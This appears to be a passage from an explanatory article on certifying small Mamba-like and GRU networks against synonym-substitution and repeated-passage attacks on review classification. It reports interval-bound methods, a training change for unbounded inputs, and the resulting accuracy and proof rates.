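Mamba avoids one of the LSTM's problems because its multipliers are never negative and don't depend on the old state. Each entry of the state also evolves separately, so the update doesn't rotate the state. Xie and Alanwar proved that, once the method has ranges for a step's multipliers and new content, carrying intervals through the recurrence adds no looseness. When they repeated their one-token test on Mamba, the permitted change grew with the token's distance from the end, as expected when distant tokens matter less.

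But the ranges within each step can still be very loose. In the Mamba-like networks with ordinary training, intervals overstated the effect of small changes by a factor of about 500 to 178,000. They could not prove that any prediction would withstand synonym substitution, and attacks left at most about 50% accuracy, so the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 50%.

Xie and Alanwar also extended the proofs to texts of unlimited length. Suppose an attacker may repeat a passage before a review any number of times, substituting synonyms differently in each copy. As the copies accumulate, the range of states the network can be in approaches a fixed limit. The method calculates one range that includes the states after any number of copies, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many there are.

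Networks that had learned to keep their bounds tight on single reviews often failed this test. In Mamba, an entry that loses its old content slowly also takes in new content slowly. An entry that keeps 99.99% of its value at each token and takes in 0.01% of the new content reaches only 5% of its final range after 512 tokens. Training on reviews of that length barely penalises it, but over a very long text it can reach its full range. Xie and Alanwar therefore added the limit for unbounded texts to the training loss and capped how long an entry could retain information.

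With both changes, a simplified GRU whose gates ignore the old state labelled 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. The proof for any number of copies succeeded on 72.2% of reviews, 2.8 percentage points lower than for the reviews alone. 99% of Mamba's proofs still held when the passage was added, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

Networks with a cap are hard to disturb with old text partly because they forget it. After 4,096 neutral tokens, they retained no detectable information about a review they had read earlier. But in a separate task that required memory, a cap of 2,048 tokens, twice the span the network had to remember, preserved both the proofs and most of the memory.

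These networks had only two layers and no pretraining, so the results don't extend to large Mamba or hybrid language models. The repeated passage also comes before the review, whereas the phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues used came after the text that Mamba had to remember. The method also doesn't yet cover attacks that can use any wording. The proof succeeded on 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for the simplified GRU when the text before the review could be any number of repetitions of one neutral word, but on none when an attacker could build that text from eight different words in any order.
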